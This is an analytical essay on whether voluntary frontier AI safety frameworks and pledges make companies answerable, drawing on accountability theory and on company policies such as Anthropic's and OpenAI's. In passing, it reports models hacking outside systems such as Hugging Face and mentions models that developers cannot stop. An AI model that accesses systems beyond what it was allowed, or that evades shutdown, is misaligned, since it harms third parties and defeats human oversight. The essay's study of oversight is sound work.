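# Answerability without enforcement in voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks

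## What have AI companies promised, and to whom?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published rules for handling the dangers those models might pose, and have made safety promises to governments. They did most of this before any law required it. These public promises are called voluntary commitments, and most have no agreed penalty for breaking them. They cover frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level available when they are developed. The dangers they address are severe, and include help with making biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and models that act in ways their developers cannot stop.

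When a company faces no penalty for departing from its promise, it matters a good deal whether anyone can demand an explanation, whether the company gives one, and whether anything happens as a result. The answers depend partly on how the promise is worded and who received it.

### How a framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and for acting on the results. Its core is usually an if-then rule. Here is an invented one:

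> If our model can break into a well-defended company network with no human help, we will release it only once our safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts by hired testers to misuse it in that way. Until then, we will not train a stronger model.

The opening condition is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The company needs to test whether a model has reached it. For example, its engineers might build a practice network with the defences of a real firm and have the model attack it repeatedly. The safeguards could be filters that block dangerous requests, or staff who watch for suspicious accounts. The last sentence is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready.

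Each part leaves room for judgement. Somebody has to decide what counts as "well-defended". A model may also fail the test only because the engineers gave it poor tools or too little time, so some companies promise to draw out its full ability before they judge it. Most frameworks also cover security, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the company's filters or other protections.

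OpenAI's rules have two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

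Not every framework has all these parts. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve companies describe safeguards for release, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the rules. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for holding back a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. METR recorded whether each element was present, so a vague intention counts the same as a detailed procedure. The comparison dates from December 2025, and several companies have issued new versions since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for instance, opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and rules for risk reports, which are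 periodic assessments of the severe risks from the company's models and the safeguards against them.

The companies also draw their thresholds in different ways, as the versions that METR compared make plain:

- Anthropic drew one line at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
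- OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons has a built-in comparison: how much does the model help a novice, relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021?
- Meta looked at whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it had written down. A model that added nothing to what people could already do by other means would presumably fall short of that.
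- Google DeepMind worked backwards from the harm. It mapped the main paths to a severe outcome and set the threshold at the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow one.

xAI relied more on scores. Its December 2025 version made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie; by June 2026 it had replaced that number with a general description of acceptable risk. Two companies could therefore examine equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions, and each be following its own rules.

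### Which companies have one

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. The dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study based on every public version Zhu could retrieve.

| Company | Framework | First version | Latest version as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 8 July 2026 (version 3.4) |
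| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 (beta) | 15 April 2025 (version 2) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 17 April 2026 (version 3.1) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, now the Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 3 February 2025 | 7 April 2026 (version 2) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, now the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 30 June 2026 |

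Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA have also published frontier AI safety frameworks, bringing the total to twelve companies. METR reported the same total in December 2025, as did Zhu in September 2026.

Unlike the promises to governments, a framework has no named recipient. The company posts it on its own website for anyone to read, and no particular reader has a recognised claim to an explanation if the company departs from it.

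### What companies have promised governments

| Date | Pledge | Who promised what to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven American companies, joined later by others, promised the Biden administration to test models before release, partly through outside experts, and to protect model weights. |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | Developers that adopt the code promise the G7 governments, which issued it, to manage risks throughout a model's life and to report publicly on its abilities and limits. |
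| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Sixteen companies, later twenty, promised the British and South Korean governments to publish a safety framework and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within its limits. |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six American companies promised President Trump internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. |
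| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Nine or ten companies, depending on the list, promised the signatory governments to disclose known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and be able to shut models down. |

The G7 entry differs slightly from the rest in that the governments wrote the code and invited developers to follow it, so its publication did not by itself commit any company.

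### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text matters most for the frameworks because the companies that signed it promised governments they would write them. Britain and South Korea announced it at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. The British government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May and last added signatories on 7 February 2025. The original sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

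The signatories promised to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they would do so by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks. They had until the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The remaining promises fall under three outcomes.

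**Outcome 1: companies identify, assess and manage risks.** This is the longest part and contains five numbered commitments. A company will assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them and give examples. Trusted actors, including the company's home government "as appropriate", should have input. Under a footnote, the company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as breaches can be assessed. The company will also describe its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It makes a pause commitment not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. It will also keep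 investing in its ability to meet these commitments.

**Outcome 2** is that companies are accountable for developing and deploying their models safely. Its single commitment is that the company will keep the promises of Outcome 1 and, to do so, will maintain internal accountability and governance frameworks and assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources. This accountability is almost entirely internal, and no outside body has the job of questioning the company.

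**Outcome 3: companies are appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments.** The company will publish information on how it is carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share the details it withholds with trusted actors, such as its home government. It will also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to it. Because of the phrase "if at all", a company could meet the wording of this commitment by announcing that no outsider is involved.

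The companies also said that their approaches to all three outcomes "may evolve in the future". They promised to announce any changes in public updates and explain their reasons.

### The two pledges of autumn 2026

The White House accord is much shorter. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, put it at two pages, one of them for signatures. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed. They agreed to four layers of control:

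1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. The companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
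4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that repairs happen.

Unlike the Seoul signatories, the six companies did not have to set risk thresholds. The accord covers who does the checking but does not define what level of risk would be too high. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories acknowledged that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start".

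Six weeks later, governments and companies signed a joint text, the Paris Call. Published copies differ in their signatories and slightly in their wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with the call still open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government's list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas in need of urgent results, but the Canadian copy omits the word.

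In their part of the text, developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, and to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, and only "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management and of reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They promise to support outside evaluation only where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that allows little outside testing today could argue that this promise doesn't require it to allow more.

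All the signatories make a firmer commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. The force of this commitment in each country depends on whether such standards exist there.

### What "voluntary" means

The word covers three freedoms. The company chose to make the promise, it wrote the content, and it can revise what it wrote.

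Companies chose which pledges to join. Anthropic and OpenAI joined both pledges of autumn 2026, the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI signed the accord but are on neither list for the Paris Call, while Microsoft and Mistral AI are on the Paris lists but did not sign the accord. No law required companies to sign, but they could still be pressured to. In Basu's account, Trump "extracted" the accord from executives at a White House table after a run of alarming safety failures at their companies.

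AI companies have the most control over the promises in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026. Pledges to governments are joint texts, so a company has less say over the wording and cannot change it alone. In Seoul, the signatories promised to publish frameworks and set thresholds, but each company decided where its own thresholds would lie. A company can also change its framework, including the thresholds and the pause commitments, without the other signatories' agreement.

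Companies use their freedom to revise their frameworks, some of them often. Anthropic issued nine numbered versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, the company announced that Astra had reached the threshold.

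California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to maintain one and to send each update to the EU's AI Office.

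## What does it mean to hold a company to account?

Theories of accountability describe what must be in place before a complaint about a broken promise obliges a company to do anything. Political scientists developed most of them for ministers, civil servants and international bodies such as the World Bank, but the theories fit companies reasonably well.

A hypothetical company called Larkfield promises to publish a safety report before it releases each new model. It then releases a model without a report.

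### Answering and enforcing

Schedler split accountability into two parts in a 1999 chapter of *The Self-Restraining State*, a book about how new democracies can keep their governments in check. Answerability is the obligation of public officials to inform others about what they are doing and to explain it. Enforcement is the capacity of overseers to punish officials who violate their duties. Goetz and Jenkins (2004), in *Accountability*, describe enforcement as punishing "poor or criminal performance", so the conduct need not be illegal. For Larkfield, answerability would mean telling somebody why there was no report, and enforcement would require somebody who could penalize the company for the omission.

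Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), described accountability as a relationship between two parties. The actor is the person or organisation that has to explain its conduct. The forum is whoever receives the explanation and can question it, such as a journalist, a parliament or a court. Their dealings have three stages:

1. Information: the actor reports what it did and tries to justify it. Larkfield tells a parliamentary committee that its testers ran out of time.
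2. Discussion: the forum asks questions. The committee wants to know who decided to release the model anyway, and whether the tests have finished since.
3. Consequences: the forum passes judgement, and the actor may suffer for it. The committee finds the excuse inadequate and urges government departments to stop buying the model.

The committee itself cannot cancel contracts. Bovens allowed for this, because ombudsmen and audit offices often work the same way. They expose waste and recommend fixes, then leave it to parliament to pressure the minister.

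Bovens's definition excludes much of what people loosely call accountability. The actor must feel obliged to explain itself, the explanation must go to a specific forum, and the forum must be able to ask questions. A blog post in which Larkfield regretted the missing report would meet none of these conditions, however candid it was. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, though, and Bovens gives voluntary audits as an example. A promise that no law required can therefore start an accountability relationship, as long as there is a forum to receive the explanation. Frontier safety frameworks are weak on this point because they name no recipient.

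Even a determined forum may struggle to find the right person to question. Bovens called this the problem of many hands. At Larkfield, testers fell behind, a manager set the release date and the chief executive approved it. The forum could treat the company as a single actor, call in the chief executive to take the blame for everyone, hold any employee responsible for the company's conduct as a whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens thought the last approach was the fairest. Courts and regulators often choose the first, which spares them from working out who did what.

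Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, applied this relationship to AI. They treat accountability as answerability at its core and give three conditions for it:

- The actor and the forum recognise each other's authority. Without that, a report is only a favour.
- The forum can interrogate the actor from outside. An actor that answers only to itself is not accountable at all.
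- The forum's scrutiny limits how the actor can use its power.

The internal accountability that the Seoul signatories promised may not meet the second condition, because employees may well answer to their board while the company as a whole answers to nobody.

Novelli and colleagues also point out that AI makes the problem of many hands worse. A harmful output can come from biased training data, a programming error, misuse by a customer, or some mixture. The missing report is a simple case, because someone at Larkfield chose to go ahead. If the model had done something no tester foresaw, it would be much harder to say whose conduct needed explaining.

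### Who is entitled to ask?

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, found two competing answers in political theory to the question of whom power-holders should answer to. Under the delegation model, they answer to the people who entrusted them with power, while under the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. For example, the delegation model makes the World Bank accountable to the governments that created and fund it, especially rich ones like the United States. The participation model makes it accountable to the poor people affected by its projects. People using different models can therefore disagree about whether the Bank is accountable and each be right by their own standard.

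Neither model suits a company whose products might cause a catastrophe. In the delegation model, shareholders delegate power to managers, but Grant and Keohane saw little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm profits at the expense of outsiders. The participation model includes too many people. Grant and Keohane noted that if being affected by a decision were enough to give people a say, anyone who buys petrol could take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. An AI model that helped somebody make a biological weapon could affect nearly everyone, and no organised global public exists to speak for them.

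A promise gives outsiders another basis for asking a company for an account. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability needs general agreement on the standards and on who has the right to apply them. Larkfield wrote its own standard, so it can hardly call that standard illegitimate, but its promise doesn't settle who may apply it. A pledge to a government goes a little further, since the government can at least say that the company made the pledge to it.

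### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identified seven accountability mechanisms at work in world politics. The table applies them to AI companies.

| Mechanism | Possible forum for an AI company | Possible leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Board of directors or senior managers, over the people below them | Cutting pay, blocking promotion, dismissal |
| Supervisory | Regulator with authority over the company | Demanding information, restricting what the company may do |
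| Fiscal | Funder that pays in instalments and requires reports | Withholding the next payment |
| Legal | Court | Damages, fines, orders to act or stop |
| Market | Customers, shareholders and lenders | Buying elsewhere, selling shares, charging more for capital |
| Peer | Other AI companies and professional bodies | Refusing to cooperate, publishing a critical review |
| Public reputational | Journalists, campaigners, researchers and the wider public | Publicity that lowers the company's standing |

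The first four rely mainly on delegated authority and the last three on participation. Grant and Keohane thought that supervision and courts constrain firms in their home countries, but that only markets and reputation constrain them globally. They expected this pressure to be stronger on well-known consumer brands than on firms the public has never heard of.

One mechanism can set off another. Suppose a newspaper reports that Larkfield's report is missing. The directors read the story, question the head of safety and cancel a bonus. A bank that uses the model moves to another supplier. Rival companies that normally exchange warnings about cyberattacks with Larkfield stop doing so until it publishes the report. A foundation that funds some of its research withholds an instalment. All of them can act without a law that requires safety reports. But a regulator can demand the report only if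 it has legal authority over Larkfield, and a court would need a legal ground, such as a contract that mentioned the reports or evidence that the company misled investors.

Few of these encounters would go through all three of Bovens's stages. The newspaper can ask questions, but Larkfield can decline to comment. The bank can leave without asking anything, which costs Larkfield money but doesn't make it explain itself. The forums would also judge by different criteria, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. The bank may care only about its own data, and the directors mostly about the embarrassment.

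A rule requiring Larkfield to get a regulator's approval before each release would fall outside the table. Grant and Keohane class such rules as checks and balances because they stop an action in advance, whereas accountability, as they use the word, comes after the action. In their example from the American constitution, the president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability.

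### Does an answer count if no penalty can follow?

Fernandez Torne (2017), in *Truth Commissions and the Accountability Relationships They Generate*, quotes Schedler's argument that accountability is a "radial" concept. The full version has both answerability and enforcement, but lesser versions can lack one of them and still count as accountability. The concept can therefore include truth commissions, the official inquiries that some countries hold after a period of violence or repression, which may establish what happened without being able to punish anyone.

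Novelli and colleagues similarly hold that a system lacking one of the usual goals of accountability, such as enforcement, is still a form of accountability, though a surrogate for full accountability. Their examples include ombudsmen, who monitor officials and recommend improvements, and international affairs, where there is no central government to impose sanctions. If only systems with penalties counted, there would be little accountability to study in either setting.

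Lindberg (2013) counted more than a hundred usages of the word but rejected the radial view, wanting a core meaning that would separate accountability from other ways to restrain power. Grant and Keohane also make sanctions part of their definition. Bovens gave the most practical reason for this, which is that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". If Larkfield knows it can't be penalized, it has little reason to give the committee a careful answer, or even to turn up. Bovens requires only that a penalty be possible, so a forum that hears a good explanation and imposes no penalty has still held the actor to account.

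At the opposite extreme, Kaler (2002), quoted by Novelli and colleagues, argued that the power to punish misconduct can amount to accountability even without any duty to inform, and that, if anything, it better deserves the name.

Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, offered terms that avoid the quarrel. Soft accountability means that an institution has to answer for its conduct, and hard accountability adds the possibility of sanctions or remedies. Fox also distinguished clear transparency, which reveals how an institution really behaves, from opaque transparency, which does not. If Larkfield finally published a hundred pages that named every test but gave no results, that would be opaque transparency, and a forum would have little to question the company about. A short document with the results and the name of the person who approved the release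 would be clear.

Clear information may still not lead to even soft accountability if nobody is in a position to use it. Fox returned to this problem in a later essay, *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, looking for the steps missing from the old theory that transparency curbs abuse. Grant and Keohane similarly argue that markets, peers and the public all depend on widely available information, but that it achieves little without standards, sanctions and someone strong enough to impose them fairly consistently.

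This dispute is partly about terminology. It matters little whether Larkfield's appearance before a powerless committee is called "accountability", as long as nobody mistakes it for enforcement. The dispute is also about whether companies behave better when they have to explain themselves but face no penalty, which is a question to answer with evidence from other industries. The two camps are closer than they look, because Bovens defines consequences broadly enough to include embarrassment.

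### Is a damaged reputation a sanction?

Bovens avoided the word "sanction" in the definition because it sounds formal and legal, and wrote instead that the actor "may face consequences". These can include having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Bad publicity also ruined the public image and career of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption. On this view, a forum with no legal powers can still harm the actor.

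There is a good case for treating this kind of harm as a real sanction. In the late 1990s, activists attacked Nike over the pay and conditions of workers at its contractors. Grant and Keohane note that Nike had not necessarily broken any laws, but a company with a famous brand is vulnerable to a boycott. GPSA's *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022) distinguishes social sanctions from formal ones, and defines a sanction as threatening or imposing a punishment for breaking a rule or norm. Naming and shaming a company for a broken promise seems to fit that definition.

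The same definition also shows the problem with treating reputational damage as a punishment. Somebody imposes a punishment for a breach, but a company's reputation can suffer without one. In 1995, Greenpeace demanded that Shell not dump its Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea, claiming that it held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figures. Because the central accusation was wrong, it is hard to call the damage a sanction for breaking a rule.

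Reputational pressure can also fail because the target doesn't care. Fox observed that publicity works through shame, and that the shameless may be immune to it. Powerful actors can sometimes disregard condemnation. When France, Germany and Russia denied the legitimacy of the American war in Iraq in 2003, the United States had the resources to go ahead regardless and enough support at home to ignore criticism from abroad. Grant and Keohane add that there was no firm international consensus on what would have been legitimate. A company with loyal customers and patient investors might be in a similar position, particularly if experts disagree about whether it broke its promise.

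The sensible middle position is to judge public criticism by its effects on the company. If critical articles lead customers to leave, employees to resign or lenders to charge more interest, the company has been harmed, whatever one calls it. If everyone carries on as before, the public has only passed judgement.

### A three-part test

Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, complained that arguments over whether accountability arrangements work tend to be "impressionistic and event-driven", for want of a good yardstick. A striking scandal can make a mechanism look powerful, and the next one can make it look useless. Asking the same questions of every mechanism helps to avoid this. The three-part test consists of these:

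1. Did the company answer? It has to explain the conduct at issue and respond to what people asked. A statement that avoids the question does not count.
2. Did the company change its conduct? Publishing the missing report or withdrawing the model would count. Rewording the promise to fit what the company was already doing would not.
3. Did the company bear a cost? It has to lose something it values, such as money, customers, staff or the freedom to operate. Criticism alone is not enough.

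In each case, the result has to come about because of the mechanism in question.

The first question corresponds to Schedler's answerability and the third to enforcement, so the test works whether one thinks answerability or enforcement is essential. The second question matters because people usually question Larkfield to get the report. Some theorists treat this aim as central. According to Novelli and colleagues, Mulgan calls the last stage of accountability "rectification".

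A company can meet one part of accountability and fail the others. It could explain a fault fully and honestly but change nothing, or fix the fault without ever admitting it existed. It could also pay a fine and treat it as a business expense.

A change made under pressure is not always an improvement. Grant and Keohane expected that the World Bank, after fierce criticism for building large dams, would avoid even those that would do good. An AI company that suffers for a frank safety report may well write a vaguer one next time.

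### The problem of attribution

The requirement that the mechanism cause the result is the hardest to check, because several explanations can fit the same sequence of events. If Larkfield publishes its report three weeks after the newspaper story, the story may have shamed it into acting. But the testers may have just finished their work, the bank may have complained in private, or a new law may have been about to require the report.

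Larkfield's own account is weak evidence, because a company might credit its critics in order to seem responsive, or say it had always planned to publish in order to seem responsible. Dated internal documents would be better evidence. If they show that a complete draft existed before the story appeared, the newspaper probably changed the timing at most. It would also help to know whether Larkfield fixed only the fault the newspaper had mentioned, and whether companies that had not been criticized made the same change in the same months.

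Researchers can make that last comparison properly when there are enough similar organisations. In a study summarised by the Blavatnik School of Government, Elston and Wong compared local governments that had received notice of a serious service failure, but no penalty, with a matched control group. They found that the notified authorities gave the problem more of their leaders' attention, centralised control of the failing department and moved resources to core activities. For frontier safety frameworks, a convincing control group is very hard to find, because only twelve companies publish them and the same news and new laws reach many of those companies at once.

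The mechanisms also overlap. Grant and Keohane observe that reputation plays a part in all the others, since boards, courts, customers and rivals all take it into account. If the bank dropped Larkfield after reading the newspaper, the market and publicity both contributed to the loss. It is fairest to say so rather than count the same loss twice as proof that two separate mechanisms work.

Successful deterrence is hard to observe. Accountability comes after the fact, but Bovens, like Grant and Keohane, stresses that people anticipate it and change their behavior in advance. If a company publishes every report on time because it fears bad press, there is no scandal to record. A list of known scandals will therefore contain many cases in which a mechanism failed to prevent a breach and hardly any in which it succeeded.

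A clean record doesn't show that deterrence is working. A company that never meant to skip a report would have the same record, and so would one that hid its breaches well. More persuasive evidence would be a change in several companies' behaviour soon after an accountability mechanism appeared or disappeared, or an internal company record showing that someone dropped a plan because they feared having to explain it.

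## Who receives the companies' reports, and can they check them?

A safety report starts with the people who tested the model. Executives approve it, directors may see it, and the public gets a redacted version. Governments mostly read that same version. Readers outside the company know less about the tests and have fewer ways to get questions answered, but they are less likely to depend on the company for a salary.

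### Executives, directors and trustees

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft each risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. Afterwards, they send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 as a body of people with no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to elect a growing share of the directors.

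The board and the Trust therefore usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. But they must approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because rivals' models already exist. This requirement is sensible because a company racing its competitors will be tempted to use that argument often.

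Version 3.2 of the policy, in force since 29 April 2026, gave the Trust more power. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the Trust can now request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. The power to approve reviewers is probably the most useful of these, because executives choosing their own reviewer might choose a friendly one.

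The Trust's powers have limits. A review it requests can be private, so the public may never see the criticism. The Trust also has no general veto over releasing a model. The board need only consult the Trust before amending the policy, so it could remove the new powers, although directors who owe their seats to the Trust might hesitate to do so.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety advisory group of senior staff reviews test results, judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold and recommends safeguards. The group's members work for the person they advise, who is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the decision and may reject the advice, so the group can't block a release itself. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine these decisions and require reports about them, and the board can reverse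 the decisions.

Formally, a board is the strongest forum inside a company because it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If that is right, the directors lacked basic information as well as the support they needed to uphold their decision.

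### Can staff raise the alarm?

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test or weakened a safeguard. At Anthropic, they can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients, including at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a director must be among the recipients.

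Anthropic promises to investigate complaints promptly, record what it finds and protect the person who complained from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on complaints, including those the company could not substantiate, which makes it harder for managers to hide a complaint by declaring it unfounded. When a substantiated breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public. In March 2026, the company published an expanded reporting procedure that also lets employees ask informally about a possible breach before they decide whether to report it.

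Staff need to see the full version of a risk report to catch misleading claims in it. Anthropic used to promise that version to everyone with regular security clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to everyone else with that clearance. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely. Two hundred readers is still a lot of potential objectors, but the policy doesn't prevent executives from choosing which employees are included.

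Internal checks have led to at least one public admission. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that a review of its first year under its safety policy had found a few shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk to be minimal in every case. It began to track the missing techniques systematically, and it responded to the late tests by changing the policy to allow six months between tests instead of three.

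According to Basu's summary, *The New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The targets included Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing of models. The testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

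On this account, the warnings reached people who could have acted on them but did not do what the warnings called for, so more channels for warnings would not have helped much. The staff needed someone who could overrule the executives, or at least require them to explain in writing why they were going ahead.

The episode is limited evidence for two reasons. Ordinary warnings to executives are different from a formal complaint under the Preparedness Framework, and if nobody made such a complaint, the case shows little about how OpenAI would have handled one. Large companies also receive many warnings, and newspapers write about the ones that come true. Still, the public learned of these warnings from a newspaper, after the hacking had happened.

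### What the public gets to read

The usual public report is the system card, which a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, which share much of their content with system cards but come out at different times and are meant to answer different questions.

| | System card | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | With a new model | Every three to six months, regardless of releases |
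| Models covered | Usually one model or a small family | All publicly released models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports |
| Main question | How did this model do in tests, and what safeguards does it have? | How large are the remaining risks, and do the benefits justify them? |
| Earlier promises | Not a standard topic | Changes to the safeguards in the last report, and missed safety goals |
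| Omissions | No common rule for marking them | The company discloses each redaction and aims to give a brief reason |
| Approval | Up to each company | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and the Trust |

The most valuable part of a risk report for accountability is its review of earlier safeguards and decisions. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in one report, it undertakes either to keep the safeguard in place or to report the change, usually in the next report. It must also discuss whether the decisions it made between reports to use certain powerful models internally still look reasonable. Readers can compare two reports and ask about the differences.

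One weakness of the schedule is that a report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier, and the next one may be six months away. Anthropic addresses this by publishing separate analyses of individual models. It publishes one when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from the date on which it determines that the risks are greater. Since Anthropic's own determination starts the 30 days, a slow one would delay the analysis without breaking the rule.

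Some of this reporting is frank. In its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. But when it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report on any later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. In Fox's terms, this is fairly clear transparency, because the company told readers where its judgement was weak.

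Readers have to take a company's word for most of the numbers in its reports. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, reports that its model gave useful help in only two of 100 attempts to plan a biological attack. To repeat the test, an outsider would need the questions, the marking instructions and a copy of the model without its filters, all of which Larkfield has a good reason to keep private. The outsider can check what the report says about safeguards by attacking the released model, but can't test a model that Larkfield uses only internally. Several companies have also released models without a system card, which leaves readers with no numbers to check.

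Companies sometimes reply to members of the public. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out an ambiguity in the threshold for automated research. It referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant that AI models were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it meant the first, but it had been free to ignore the question.

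### Why companies withhold information

Anthropic lists four reasons for redacting a risk report, and allows itself others:

- **Legal duties**, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties.
- **Intellectual property**, including training methods and other trade secrets.
- **Public safety**, where someone could use the information to cause harm.
- **Privacy** of individuals.

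Public safety is the most convincing reason for withholding details from a report. A precise account of which questions about pathogens got past the filters would help the next attacker. Trade secrets are also a legitimate concern, but the company benefits from withholding them, and a paragraph about training methods may also reveal a weak safeguard. The legal reason is partly within the company's control, since it can create a duty of confidentiality by agreeing to one in a contract. The Seoul commitments contain a similar exception for risky or commercially sensitive details, and each company decides when it applies.

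Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose, in general terms, when it redacts material. It warns that its justifications will often be very general too. The policy does not assign each redaction decision to a particular person, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report as a whole.

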